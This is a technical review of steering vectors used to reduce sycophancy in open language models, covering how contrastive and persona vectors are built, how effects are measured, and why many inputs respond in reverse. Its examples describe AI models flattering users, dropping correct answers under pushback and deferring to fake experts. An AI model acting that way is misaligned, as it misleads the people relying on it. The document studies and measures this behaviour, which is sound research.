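# Steering Vectors Against Sycophancy: Reliability and Side Effects

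## How a steering vector for sycophancy is built and tested

A steering vector is a fixed direction in the space of a language model's internal activations, the lists of numbers the model computes from the input text to predict the next word. Adding the vector to those activations during generation strengthens or weakens a behaviour without changing the model's weights. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of truth or good advice, has been a test case for the method since 2023. The method is appealing because a vector takes only minutes to compute and an operator can turn it up, down or off. It is harder to establish whether steering works reliably. Because it needs direct access to activations, nearly all the evidence comes from open models, with about 1 to 32 billion parameters.

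### Three forms of sycophancy

Opinion sycophancy is a model's tendency to adopt the user's opinion. For example, a user says he is a doctoral student who thinks private firms have too much influence over language research, then asks whether the model agrees. A sycophantic model says it agrees, and would also have agreed with a student who held the opposite view.

Factual sycophancy means giving up a correct answer under pushback. For example, a model names Canberra as the capital of Australia, the user insists it is Sydney, and the model agrees. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, define it as a shift from correcting a verifiably wrong claim to accepting it. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) uses a broader definition that also counts a model that confirms Sydney as the capital when first asked.

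Social sycophancy concerns the user's feelings, conduct or self-image. For example, a user describes shouting at a waiter over a small mistake and asks if that was wrong, and the model replies that the frustration was understandable and that standing up for oneself matters. *ELEPHANT* (2025), which introduced a widely used test for this form, defines social sycophancy as excessive preservation of the user's "face", a sociologist's term for the image a person wants to keep up in front of others. The models in that study offered emotional validation in 76% of cases.

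These forms of sycophancy can move in opposite directions during training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested each form on three open model families at successive stages of training. In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, the rate of abandoning correct answers fell from 65.9% in the pretrained model to 42.6% in the final one, while agreement with users' opinions rose from 71.4% to 91.7% and the social score rose from 41.2% to 74.5%. The scores moved in the same directions in the two larger families. The starting figures are rough because pretrained models produce a lot of malformed text, but it would still be a mistake to treat sycophancy as a single quantity that a vector lowers.

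### The residual stream

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector of numbers for each token position, 4,096 of them in Llama 2 7B. This running vector is the residual stream. Every layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from other positions, and a feed-forward block, which works on one position at a time. Both blocks read the running vector and add their output back to it. In the notation of *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), slightly simplified, layer ℓ performs two additions:

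m = h + Attention(h)

h_next = m + FeedForward(m)

Here h is the stream as it enters the layer and m is its state halfway through. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that the stream at any depth therefore equals the initial encoding of the token plus everything the blocks have written so far. Steering is possible because the model's parts pass information to each other by adding vectors to the stream. An engineer can add a vector too, and the later layers will process it along with the rest.

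### Contrastive activation addition

Contrastive activation addition (CAA) is the standard way to find a steering vector. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) built their sycophancy vector from forced-choice questions with two lettered answers, one of which matches the user's stated view.

1. Write out each item twice, once ending in the letter of the sycophantic answer and once in the other letter. The two texts are identical up to that last letter.
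2. Run the model on both texts and store the residual stream at a chosen layer, at the position of the answer letter.
3. Subtract the stored activation for the non-sycophantic text from the one for the sycophantic text, and average over all N items: v = (1/N) Σ [a(pᵢ, sᵢ) − a(pᵢ, nᵢ)], where pᵢ is the question, sᵢ and nᵢ are the two answers, and a is the activation.
4. While the model generates a reply, replace the stream h at that layer with h' = h + αv. The steering strength α is positive to increase sycophancy and negative to reduce it.

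Both prompts in a pair contain the same question, so its contribution to the activation should cancel, leaving only the difference made by the answer. To check that a single letter carries enough meaning, Panickssery and colleagues let Llama 2 7B Chat continue writing after each letter. After the sycophantic letter, the model typically gave reasons for agreeing with the user, even in cases where it would normally have disagreed.

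If the sycophantic answer is usually (A), the mean difference will also push the model towards the letter A. Yang and colleagues therefore drew 450 items in which A was the sycophantic answer exactly half the time. They also built a second vector from 300 items of the older CAA set, and the two were nearly parallel (cosine similarity between 0.89 and 0.96, where 1 means the same direction). Both sets use the same format, a short biography followed by an opinion question, so the agreement shows that the particular items matter little, but not whether the format matters.

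### A toy example

Suppose activations had three coordinates instead of thousands. The first increases with agreement, the second increases with warmth of tone, and the third is +1 when the answer is A and −1 when it is B. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Item | Sycophantic answer | Other answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (A is sycophantic) | (5, 4, 1) | (1, 1, −1) | (4, 3, 2) |
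| 2 (B is sycophantic) | (6, 2, −1) | (2, −1, 1) | (4, 3, −2) |

The mean difference is v = (4, 3, 0). The letter component is zero because the sycophantic answer was balanced between A and B; if it had been A in both items, v would have been (4, 3, 2). Warmth remains in the vector because the sycophantic answers in this small dataset were also the warmer ones, and averaging cannot separate the two.

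Suppose a new input has h = (3, 2, 1). Projecting h onto v measures how far it reaches along v's direction. The sycophantic answers in the table lie at 6.4 and 6.0, the others at 1.4 and 1.0, and the new input at 3.6. Subtracting half of v (α = −0.5) gives (1, 0.5, 1), which lies at 1.1, within the range of the non-sycophantic examples. Subtracting all of v (α = −1) gives (−1, −1, 1), at −1.4, which is below every example in the table. Doubling the strength to α = −2 gives (−5, −4, 1), at −6.4.

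Doubling α doubles the shift in the activation, from 5 units to 10. The behaviour may not change in proportion, because the later layers are not linear. The reply might hardly change, or it might become incoherent. The shift is also the same for every input, including one that started at 1.0 and needed no correction.

### Persona vectors

CAA requires labelled question-and-answer pairs, whereas an automated pipeline can build a persona vector from only a description of the trait. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) credits the persona vector method to Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) and describes it as an extension of CAA.

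The pipeline starts with pairs of system prompts, the instructions a chat model receives before the user's first message. One prompt in each pair tells the model to display the trait, and the other tells it to do the opposite. *Persona Matters* (2026) used five variants of each instruction and 20 questions likely to bring out the trait. The model answers every question under both kinds of prompt, and a second language model, the judge, rates the answers from 0 to 100. Researchers then discard answers that are incoherent or don't show what their prompt asked for. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), which built a sycophancy vector for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct among others, Claude Haiku 3.5 wrote the prompt pairs, the model produced 400 responses, and the cut-off for keeping a response was a rating of 50.

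After the filtering, the builder averages the residual stream over all the tokens in each remaining response. The steering vector is the mean of these averages for the responses that show the trait, minus the mean for those that don't. The builder should then test the vector on questions that weren't used to build it. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), which adapted the set-up to models without chat training, used 20 questions for extraction and another 20 for evaluation.

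In a CAA pair only one letter differs, which leaves little room for confounds, but the vector comes from a multiple-choice format that few users write in. In a persona pair the entire reply differs, so the mean also includes differences in length, vocabulary and enthusiasm. The model also writes these replies under instruction, and its internal activity may differ from when it gives in to a user without being told to.

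Baez and colleagues used a method between these two. They wrote conversations in which the user pushes back with one of ten stock phrases, let the model reply without telling it to be sycophantic, and had GPT-5 label the replies as sycophantic, non-sycophantic or neither. For each form of sycophancy, they kept 500 sycophantic and 500 non-sycophantic replies, trimmed so that the average lengths matched, and recorded the activations at the token that ends the model's turn. A human annotator agreed with GPT-5's labels on 88 of 100 sampled cases.

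### What the builder has to choose

The first choice is which layer to steer. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer of Llama 2 7B Chat and found the strongest effects around layer 13 of 32. Most others have used a layer near the middle or slightly past it, some after a search and some by convention. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, had no published layer for one of their models, so they took the layer chosen for a smaller related model and scaled it up in proportion to depth. They concede that it may not be the best layer. Panickssery and colleagues chose their layer by its effect on the same 50 questions they used for evaluation, which somewhat inflates the measured effect.

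Token positions matter both when reading activations and when adding the vector. Panickssery and colleagues added their vector only at positions after the user's prompt. Yang and colleagues added theirs at every position, which also changes how the model processes the prompt. Panickssery and colleagues suggested that steering at fewer positions might allow stronger steering before the text degrades, but they did not test this.

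The strength α can't be interpreted without knowing the length of v, which depends on how v is normalised. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, rescale every vector to length 1, and then need a strength of 2000 on Gemma 2 27B but only 200 on Qwen 3 32B, whose activations are smaller at the steered layer. Yang and colleagues measure α in standard deviations of the activations along v, which makes settings roughly comparable between layers and models. Panickssery and colleagues equalised lengths across behaviours but kept the differences between layers. The residual stream tends to grow from layer to layer, so adding a vector of fixed length has a relatively weaker effect in later layers.

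| Work | Models | Steered layer | Activations read at | Scale of α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panickssery and colleagues | Llama 2 7B Chat | 13 | answer letter | lengths equalised across behaviours; mainly −1 and +1 |
| Yang and colleagues | SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B, Tülu 3 8B | 15, 13, 12 | answer letter | standard deviations, −3 to +3 |
| Kelkar and colleagues | Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B | 22 of 46, 32 of 64 | final prompt token | vector of length 1; −2000 and −200 for CAA |
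| Zeng and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 20 most often | average over response | multiples of the persona vector, 0 to 2.5 |
| Tang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B | 20, 16, 34 | average over response | multiples of the persona vector, 0 to 3 |

How α is chosen affects how much the results can be trusted. Kelkar and colleagues chose α on one half of the questions and tested it on the other, repeating the split with different random seeds, but 12 to 15% of the test questions in each run also appeared in the tuning half of another run.

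Most studies subtract the vector during generation. Tang and colleagues also study preventative steering, which adds the vector for the unwanted trait during fine-tuning so that the weights don't need to learn the trait, then removes the vector afterwards.

### Three ways to measure the effect

The finest-grained measure is the log-probability difference on a forced-choice item, log p(sycophantic answer) − log p(other answer). Zero means the model gives both answers equal probability, and a fall under steering means less sycophancy. The measure detects shifts too small to change the chosen answer, but it also picks up any bias towards an option's letter. Gemma 2 27B favoured option A 93% of the time in Kelkar and colleagues' tests, so they presented every question with the answers in both orders.

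The difference also leaves out everything except the two letters. If a model gives the sycophantic letter a probability of 0.6 and the other 0.3, the difference in log-probability is about 0.69. If heavy steering cuts these to 0.06 and 0.03, the difference stays the same, even though the model now puts 91% of its probability on something that isn't an answer. Yang and colleagues guard against this by tracking the total probability on the two letters and discarding any setting where it drops below half its unsteered value.

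The sycophancy rate is a simpler measure. It is the share of items on which the model picks the user's side, or the share of free-text replies that a judge labels sycophantic. The rate is coarse, since it doesn't change when a model goes from near-certain agreement to barely preferring agreement, but a tiny shift across the midpoint counts in full. On two-option items, a model that has broken down and guesses at random scores about 50%. Qwen 3 32B starts at 84% on the questions that Kelkar and colleagues used, so a fall to 50% could mean that the model has become even-handed or that it has stopped making sense. Kelkar and colleagues therefore flag a setting as degraded when the rate falls to about 50% and the log-probability difference also approaches that of random vectors.

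Neither of these measures assesses what the model would write to a user. Kelkar and colleagues give an example in which a user argues for empiricism as John Locke. Steering changed Gemma's reply from flattery and agreement to respectful disagreement, but its recorded choice between the two lettered answers stayed the same.

A judge score on open-ended text is closer to what people care about. The steered model answers ordinary prompts, and another model rates each reply for sycophancy and usually for coherence (whether it is still fluent and on topic). The ratings depend heavily on the judge's instructions. *FIGS* (2026) shows that the validation scorer in the *ELEPHANT* test flags any acknowledgement of the user's feelings, even one that opens a correct and independent reply, so a vector could improve the score just by making the model colder. The choice of judge model may matter less. Zeng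 and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini and the open model gpt-oss-20b rate the same steered texts, and both sets of scores rose and fell with steering strength in much the same way, though the two judges could share a bias.

Judging is also slow enough that samples tend to be small. Yang and colleagues tested their vectors on 20 prompts built around plausible but mistaken beliefs. Subtracting three standard deviations lowered the average score, out of 100, from 23.0 to 16.8 on SmolLM3, from 27.2 to 16.2 on OLMo 3 and from 21.5 to 16.2 on Tülu 3. Only the OLMo drop is more than twice its standard error. Adding the vector had a much larger effect on SmolLM3 and Tülu 3, raising their scores by 26.5 and 20.2 points, perhaps because low starting scores leave little room to fall.

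### The early work on Llama 2

The first sycophancy vectors date from the summer of 2023, and most later work builds on them. In *Reducing sycophancy and improving honesty via activation steering*, Nina Panickssery (whom later papers often cite as Rimsky) took 5,000 pairs about opinions from a sycophancy dataset that the AI company Anthropic had published. She ran them through Llama 2 7B, a base model without chat training, and read the activations at layer 29 of 32, much later than researchers would now choose. She then tested the vector on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions but in which the user states no opinion. Adding the vector made the answers less truthful, and subtracting it made them more truthful. When asked where fortune cookies came from, the model answered China with the vector added and called the matter a bit of a mystery with it subtracted. Panickssery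 inferred that opinion sycophancy and the repeating of falsehoods partly share a cause. Oddly, the effect was weaker on questions written specifically to elicit sycophancy.

The CAA paper followed in December 2023. It tested seven behaviours on chat-trained models and used 1,000 pairs to build the sycophancy vector. This vector did not steer forced-choice answers consistently, although the paper claims that CAA does so for all the behaviours tested. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the average probability of the sycophantic answer was 0.69 without steering. It fell to 0.54 with the vector subtracted, as intended, but it also fell, to 0.62, with the vector added. The 13B model showed the same pattern (0.63 unsteered, 0.56 subtracted, 0.60 added). For each of the other six behaviours, adding the vector raised the score and subtracting it lowered the score.

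Results on open-ended replies looked better. GPT-4 rated the 7B model's sycophancy at 0.58 out of 10 without steering, 0.26 with the vector subtracted and 1.26 with it added. These changes are in the intended directions, but the unsteered model had very little sycophancy to remove. On TruthfulQA, the gain from subtracting the vector had shrunk to 0.01 for the 7B model and 0.02 for the 13B, small enough that Panickssery and colleagues asked for more investigation. The forced-choice and open-ended figures are averages over 50 prompts each, so they could hide individual prompts on which steering had the opposite of its intended effect.

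## Average effects and reversed effects on single inputs

The early results on Llama 2 were averages over 50 prompts. In a working assistant, a sycophancy vector's effect on each reply also matters. If the vector makes seven replies in ten less sycophantic and the other three more so, the average improves, but three users in ten get a worse reply than they would have without it.

### Steerability

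Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, proposed a measure that works for one input as well as for a whole dataset. They take a forced-choice item and steer the model at seven strengths, from α = −1.5 to α = +1.5 in steps of 0.5, where α multiplies the raw mean-difference vector. At each strength they record m(α), the model's preference for the target answer. They compute it from logits, the scores a model gives each possible next token before turning them into probabilities, but the difference between two logits is the same number as the log-probability difference described earlier. Then they fit a straight line through the seven points. The slope of that line is the steerability:

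s = Σ α · m(α) / Σ α²

The sums run over the seven strengths, and the denominator is 7. The formula is this short only because the strengths are symmetric around zero. With a steerability of 1, each extra unit of strength multiplies the odds of the target answer by about 2.7.

An input with negative steerability is called anti-steerable. On such an input, adding a sycophancy vector makes the model less likely to side with the user, and subtracting the vector makes the model more likely to do so.

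For a dataset, Tan and colleagues fit the line to the average of m over all inputs. Because the slope is a weighted sum of the m values, the result equals the average of the slopes for single inputs and does not reflect how much those slopes vary.

Here are ten invented inputs. Suppose that an operator subtracts the vector (α = −1) and, for simplicity, that m changes linearly with α. A positive difference means the model picks the sycophantic answer.

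| Input | Difference, unsteered | Steerability | Difference at α = −1 | Sycophantic answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 3.0 | −1.0 | yes, then no |
| 2 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 | yes, still yes |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.0 | −0.8 | yes, then no |
| 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | yes, still yes |
| 5 | 0.4 | 1.0 | −0.6 | yes, then no |
| 6 | −0.8 | 0.5 | −1.3 | no, still no |
| 7 | 1.5 | −0.2 | 1.7 | yes, still yes |
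| 8 | −0.3 | −0.4 | 0.1 | no, then yes |
| 9 | 2.2 | −0.6 | 2.8 | yes, still yes |
| 10 | −0.9 | −1.3 | 0.4 | no, then yes |
| Mean | 1.13 | 0.80 | 0.33 | |

The mean steerability is 0.8, and the average preference for the sycophantic answer falls from 1.13 to 0.33. These averages alone make the vector look successful, but they don't show that inputs 7 to 10 are anti-steerable. On inputs 8 and 10, steering changes a non-sycophantic answer into a sycophantic one. Since steering also corrects three sycophantic answers, the sycophancy rate drops only from seven in ten to six in ten.

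Testing on more inputs doesn't solve this, because a larger dataset reduces the standard error of the mean but not the spread between inputs. If steerability followed a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of these ten inputs (0.8 and 1.44), about 29% of inputs would be anti-steerable, however many the researcher tested.

A slope can also mislead because the line covers both positive and negative strengths, so it can rise even when adding the vector has the wrong effect. In the CAA paper, adding the vector to Llama 2 7B Chat lowered the average probability of the sycophantic answer, though by less than subtracting it did. A line through the three averages still rises by 0.04 per unit of strength, which counts as positive steerability. Since the average fell, adding the vector must have lowered the probability on at least some of the 50 prompts.

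### How many inputs reverse

Tan and colleagues measured steerability on 40 datasets, using Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. Most of the datasets came from a large collection of test questions that a language model had written, with 1,000 questions for each persona or behaviour. The 40 also included the sycophancy set from the CAA paper. Tan and colleagues used 40% of each dataset to build the vector, 10% to choose settings and 50% for testing, whereas the CAA paper had tuned and tested on the same questions.

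Steerability varied widely within every dataset, and every dataset had some inputs with negative values. On several datasets almost half the inputs were anti-steerable.

Almost half of inputs can be anti-steerable for two different reasons. If a vector has almost no effect, small random shifts fall on either side of zero, and about half the inputs count as anti-steerable. Such a vector is useless but fairly harmless. On datasets with low steerability, however, Tan and colleagues often found two separate clusters of inputs, and on some of these datasets one cluster lay below zero. In those cases, the model responds to the vector, but in opposite directions on different questions.

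Switching to another model may not help much. The two models differ in size, architecture and training data, yet the datasets that were easy to steer in one were mostly easy to steer in the other (a rank correlation of 0.77, where 1 means the same order). Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. Steering was somewhat weaker on average when they tested their vectors under changed prompts.

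In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) compared seven ways of building the steering vector on 36 multiple-choice datasets, again steering Llama 2 7B Chat at layer 13. The methods differed in whether the prompt already ended in an answer, whether it opened with an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and whether it included five worked examples. They built each vector from 250 items and tested it on 500 others. They counted an input as anti-steerable if adding the raw vector once (α = +1) lowered the preference for the target answer.

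All seven recipes raised the target behaviour on average, and none clearly beat the others. About a third of all samples moved in the opposite direction, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets.

A shortage of training items is unlikely to be the reason. When Braun and colleagues used the same recipe on different random samples of 200 or more items, the resulting vectors were almost identical, with cosine similarities above 0.99. Vectors from different recipes had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. Some were nearly at right angles to each other but still steered about equally well, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each recipe finds the model's single direction for the behaviour.

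Both papers draw their conclusions from the datasets as a group. The figure of "about a third" therefore describes CAA vectors in general, and the figure for a sycophancy vector could be well above or below it. The CAA paper's averages, which come from the same model and layer, suggest that sycophancy is not among the most reliably steered behaviors. Also, Braun and colleagues counted reversals when adding the vector, but an operator who wants less sycophancy will subtract it. The two counts would agree if the model's response to steering were linear, but the Llama 2 figures show that it isn't.

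### Answer letters, "Yes" and scattered differences

In the toy example of the previous section, balancing the answers between A and B removed the letter from the vector. Tan and colleagues balanced their datasets in the same way, for "Yes" and "No" as well as A and B, but on some datasets the vector still worked much better when the target answer was A, and on others when it was B. With "Yes" and "No" answers, vectors tended to work better towards "Yes".

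Tan and colleagues call this steerability bias. The slope depends on which letter is the target. For example, a model could have a steerability of 2 when the target is A and −0.5 when the target is B. Its average on a balanced dataset would be 0.75, even though half the inputs would be anti-steerable. The more familiar bias towards option A raises m by the same amount at every strength and leaves the slope unchanged, so a researcher can correct for it by subtracting a constant.

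Answer letters and the word "Yes" explained much of the variation between inputs on some datasets. On others, most of the variation was unexplained, so there may be other biases that nobody has looked for. Tan and colleagues also suggest that some labels cover several behaviours that the model represents separately. This seems plausible for sycophancy, because its opinion, factual and social forms can move in opposite directions during training.

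Braun and colleagues looked for the cause in the activations. Let dᵢ be the activation difference for a single training pair, so that the steering vector v is the average of all the dᵢ. Their first predictor is how closely the single differences line up with that average:

cos(dᵢ, v) = dᵢ · v / (|dᵢ| |v|)

The two differences in the toy example, (4, 3, 2) and (4, 3, −2), each have a cosine of 0.93 with their mean, (4, 3, 0). If the differences were instead (8, 0, 0) and (−2, 0, 0), their mean would be (3, 0, 0) and the cosines would be 1 and −1. For the second item, the sycophantic answer lies opposite to v, so adding v moves the activation towards the non-sycophantic answer. Items like this can easily occur when the differences are scattered.

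The other predictor is the discriminability index d′, which measures how well the two kinds of answer separate along v. Braun and colleagues project every activation onto the line through the two group means and rescale it so that the means sit at +1 and −1. In its usual definition, d′ is the distance between the means divided by the standard deviation within the groups:

d′ = (μ₊ − μ₋) / σ

After the rescaling, the distance between the means is 2. If σ is 0.5, d′ is 4, and a cut halfway between the means puts about 2% of normally distributed activations on the wrong side. If σ is 2, d′ is 1, and about 31% end up on the wrong side.

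Datasets with higher cosines and a higher d′ had larger steering effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs. A builder can compute both numbers before steering, which makes them an easy warning sign to check. But both are measured over a whole dataset, so they can't be used to predict which users' prompts will reverse the steering effect. The evidence so far comes from one 7-billion-parameter model and multiple-choice questions.

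A low cosine can also come from the answer format. If the letter had a larger effect in the toy example, so that the two differences were (4, 3, 10) and (4, 3, −10), their mean would still be (4, 3, 0), but their cosines with it would drop to 0.45 even though the trait was as consistent as before.

### Adding and subtracting in three newer models

Yang and colleagues tested sycophancy vectors on 300 opinion items not used to build them, again measuring strength in standard deviations. On SmolLM3, the average probability of the sycophantic answer fell from 0.83 to 0.57 at a strength of −3, as intended. At +3 it also fell, to 0.65, instead of rising. OLMo 3 showed the same pattern less strongly, and on Tülu 3 the fall at +3 was small, from 0.79 to 0.76.

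Yang and colleagues found that strong positive steering made the models lean heavily towards the word "Agree". In one item, a language researcher called Mark rejects the view that work on interpreting black-box models is on the wrong track, and the model is asked whether it agrees that most such work is on the wrong track. The sycophantic answer is "Disagree", so steering the model towards "Agree" makes it more likely to contradict Mark. "Disagree" was the sycophantic answer on 100 of the 300 items.

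Yang and colleagues swapped the two options to find out whether steering favoured the word "Agree" or the letter A. In the original order, a strength of +3 raised SmolLM3's log-odds of A over B by 3.5. With the options swapped, it lowered them by 1.4. If the two effects add, 2.5 of the original shift was towards "Agree" and 1.1 was towards the letter A. This is a rough estimate, since a third of the items don't offer "Agree" as an option.

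We can also use their figures to work out which items reversed. They report the average shift towards the letter A and the average shift towards the sycophantic answer. Since A is the sycophantic answer on half the items, we can calculate the average shift for each half from these two numbers.

| Model | Strength | Change where A is sycophantic | Change where B is sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | −3 | −5.8 | +1.1 |
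| SmolLM3 3B | +3 | +1.6 | −5.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B | −3 | −3.3 | 0.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | +3 | 0.0 | −2.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B | −3 | −2.3 | −2.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B | +3 | −1.0 | −0.6 |

The changes are in the log-probability difference, so they should be negative when the vector is subtracted and positive when it is added. On SmolLM3, subtracting the vector lowered the difference by 2.4 on average over all items. But on the half where B was the sycophantic answer, it made the model more sycophantic on average. The overall average is negative only because the difference fell so much on the other half, where A was the sycophantic answer. On OLMo 3, subtraction reduced sycophancy on the A items and had no effect on average on the B items.

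In Tülu 3, by contrast, subtracting the vector lowered sycophancy equally in both halves, but adding it also lowered sycophancy a little in both. Yang and colleagues attribute the poor results of positive steering to a letter effect. This explanation fits SmolLM3 fairly well but fits Tülu 3 badly, because a uniform push towards one letter would raise sycophancy in one half and lower it in the other.

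Yang and colleagues then steered only the assistant's turn, leaving the model's processing of the prompt alone. In SmolLM3, this removed the push towards a letter and most of the effect. The log-odds of the average sycophantic probability moved by −0.11 at −3 and by +0.06 at +3. Random vectors of the same length, applied at every position, moved them by −0.13 and +0.06 on average. This comparison somewhat understates the vector's relative effect, because steering fewer positions is a weaker intervention, but little of SmolLM3's forced-choice result seems to have been about sycophancy. Tülu 3 kept a somewhat larger effect in the right direction (−0.37 and +0.13), and OLMo 3 had none.

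The results of the open-ended test are more favourable. Each of its 20 prompts ends with a request for agreement. In one, a man wants to hear that his feeble wedding toast will be a hit; in another, a teacher has told a class that blood is blue inside the body; in a third, a student wants to invest a loan in rare sneakers. GPT-4.1-mini scored each reply for sycophancy from 0 to 100, and Yang and colleagues counted how many steered replies scored higher or lower than the unsteered reply to the same prompt.

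| Model | Strength | Rose | Fell | Unchanged | Mean change (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | −3 | 3 | 8 | 9 | −6.2 (4.2) |
| SmolLM3 3B | +3 | 14 | 0 | 6 | +26.5 (6.7) |
| OLMo 3 7B | −3 | 0 | 12 | 8 | −11.0 (3.2) |
| OLMo 3 7B | +3 | 9 | 4 | 7 | +0.8 (3.4) |
| Tülu 3 8B | −3 | 3 | 6 | 11 | −5.2 (3.3) |
| Tülu 3 8B | +3 | 11 | 4 | 5 | +20.2 (6.7) |

Of the three models, only OLMo 3 responded more to subtracting the vector than to adding it. At +3, its mean change was close to zero even though nine replies became more sycophantic and four became less so. The asymmetry also depends on the layer. When Yang and colleagues steered OLMo 3 at layer 15 instead of 13, the mean changes were equal in size, at −7.2 and +7.2.

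Operators who want to reduce sycophancy need subtraction to work, but in two of these three models the easier effect to demonstrate is the increase in sycophancy from adding the vector. A vector that makes a model gush when added may do much less when subtracted, so a demonstration in one direction is weak evidence for the other. Subtracting more strongly did not reliably help either. On Tülu 3, a strength of −1 made nine replies less sycophantic and one more so, a slightly better result than at −3.

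These counts call for caution for two reasons. First, agreeing is the sycophantic response on all 20 prompts, so a vector that merely changed how agreeable the model is would do well here. The counts don't show whether such a vector would also make the model agree less with true statements. Second, with 20 prompts, a few reversals can be noise, because any disturbance changes the wording of a reply and may change the judge's score. Yang and colleagues checked this by steering each model at layer 15 with three random vectors of the same length. Averaged over the three vectors, scores changed by only +4.0 points on SmolLM3, −3.6 on OLMo 3 and +1.0 on Tülu 3. But one random vector lowered OLMo 3's score by 6.2 points, with nine replies scoring lower and two higher. The sycophancy vector at the same layer lowered it by 7.2 points, with eight replies scoring lower and one higher.

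### Thirty settings that all improved

*Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues, July 2026) seems to point the other way, reporting reduced sycophancy in all 30 settings tested. The settings combine five 8-billion-parameter models (Qwen3 and four versions of Llama 3) with six prompt layouts. Each prompt contains a four-option exam question and one or two invented experts who vouch for a wrong answer, and a reply counts as sycophantic if the model picks that answer. Each setting has 855 cases, from 285 questions with three wrong answers each.

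They build the vector differently from CAA. For each case in which the model followed the expert, they use integrated gradients, an attribution method, to estimate how much each token of the prompt pushed the model towards its answer. They then blank out the five most influential tokens, run the model again, and subtract the new activation at the last position from the original one. They average this difference over up to 50 cases. During the test, they add a multiple of the average to the model's activation and rescale the result to the activation's original length.

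Some of the drops were large. The rate for Llama 3.0 8B Instruct fell from 96.1% to 25.1% when two experts agreed with each other. The average rate fell from 79.2% to 41.0% across the layouts with two experts, and from 62.3% to 35.8% across those with one.

Steering lowered the sycophancy rate in all thirty settings, but each rate is an average over 855 cases, and Nguyen and colleagues do not report how individual cases changed. In one of the layouts, for example, the rate for Llama 3.0 8B without chat training fell from 33.7% to 24.3%. Steering might have corrected 9.4% of the cases and made none sycophantic, or corrected all 33.7% and made a different 24.3% sycophantic, or done anything in between. Only the most extreme settings rule out many reversals. Where 96.1% of the cases were sycophantic before steering, at most 3.9% could become so. The thirty settings are also not independent trials,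 since they share the same questions and each model uses one layer and one strength throughout.

In more than a third of the settings, the rate at which the model matched the expert's wrong answer settled between 24% and 27%, and in no setting did it end lower. A model that guesses among four options would match 25% of the time, and one that gives the same letter to every question would match about as often. A model that ignored the expert and used its own knowledge should match less often. If it knew 60% of the answers and spread its errors evenly, it would match in only about 13% of cases. The rates therefore also cast doubt on Nguyen and colleagues' interpretation that the models reached a common state in which they no longer defer to authority.

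Three settings across two models ended at exactly 24.3%, as one would expect if steering had made both models always choose the same letter. This is only a suspicion, because the paper doesn't report accuracy after steering, which would settle the question. On the small sample that Nguyen and colleagues used to choose layer and strength, two models got down to 13% and 15%. This is evidence against pure guessing, but these were the best of 20 combinations, so the low figures will be partly luck. Nguyen and colleagues also built and tuned the vector on questions from the test set.

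The method's steering vector points from the activation without the influential tokens to the activation with them, and the published formula adds it with a positive coefficient. That seems likely to strengthen the expert's influence. This may be a notation error, but if it isn't, the drop in sycophancy needs another explanation.

### Whether a reversed shift changes the answer

The figures for anti-steerable inputs may overstate the harm of steering. Tan and colleagues and Braun and colleagues count any shift in the wrong direction, however small, and a shift in log-probability doesn't always change the answer. In the table of ten invented inputs, steering caused a shift on all ten but changed only five answers. Two of the four anti-steerable inputs got sycophantic answers both before and after steering.

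In Yang and colleagues' open-ended test, 26 of 60 replies pooled from the three models became less sycophantic at a strength of −3, 28 stayed the same and 6 became more sycophantic. One reply in ten therefore got worse, compared with about one sample in three in Braun and colleagues' forced-choice tests. The models, vectors and test questions also differ, so the gap may not be due to the answer format. Still, it would be rash to assume that a third of real users would see a more sycophantic reply.

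But the objection also applies to the successes. Inputs 2 and 4 moved a long way in the right direction, and their answers did not change either. Excluding the reversals because the answer stayed the same means excluding these improvements too, which removes much of the average effect.

Looking only at the most probable answer can also understate the effect of a small shift. Many assistants sample their replies instead of always choosing the most likely token, so a change in probability changes how often users see a given answer. If only the two answers are possible, the share of sycophantic replies rises from 82% to 85% on input 7, which few people would notice, but from 29% to 60% on input 10.

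Lettered answers can miss changes as well as exaggerate them. In Kelkar and colleagues' example of the user who argues as John Locke, steering turned flattery into polite disagreement, but the chosen letter stayed the same. The most direct evidence would come from comparing free-text replies to the same prompts with and without steering, and counting how many became less sycophantic and how many became more so. Of these four studies, only the one by Yang and colleagues includes such a count, and it covers 20 prompts.

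## Whether the vector represents sycophancy inside the model

A vector might push some inputs the wrong way because it doesn't represent sycophancy. The phrase "sycophancy direction" combines three claims: that an observer can detect sycophancy from the activations, that the direction used to detect it also controls it, and that this direction is the only one that does so, or the one the model uses when it gives in to a user.

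An operator who only wants less flattery needs a vector that reduces it, and someone monitoring a model for sycophancy needs one that detects it. The vector has to match a direction the model itself uses to produce sycophancy only if the goal is to explain the behaviour or remove it at its source.

The usual argument gets from reading to the model's own mechanism like this:

1. Along some direction, activations from sycophantic replies lie apart from activations from other replies.
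2. The model therefore represents sycophancy along that direction.
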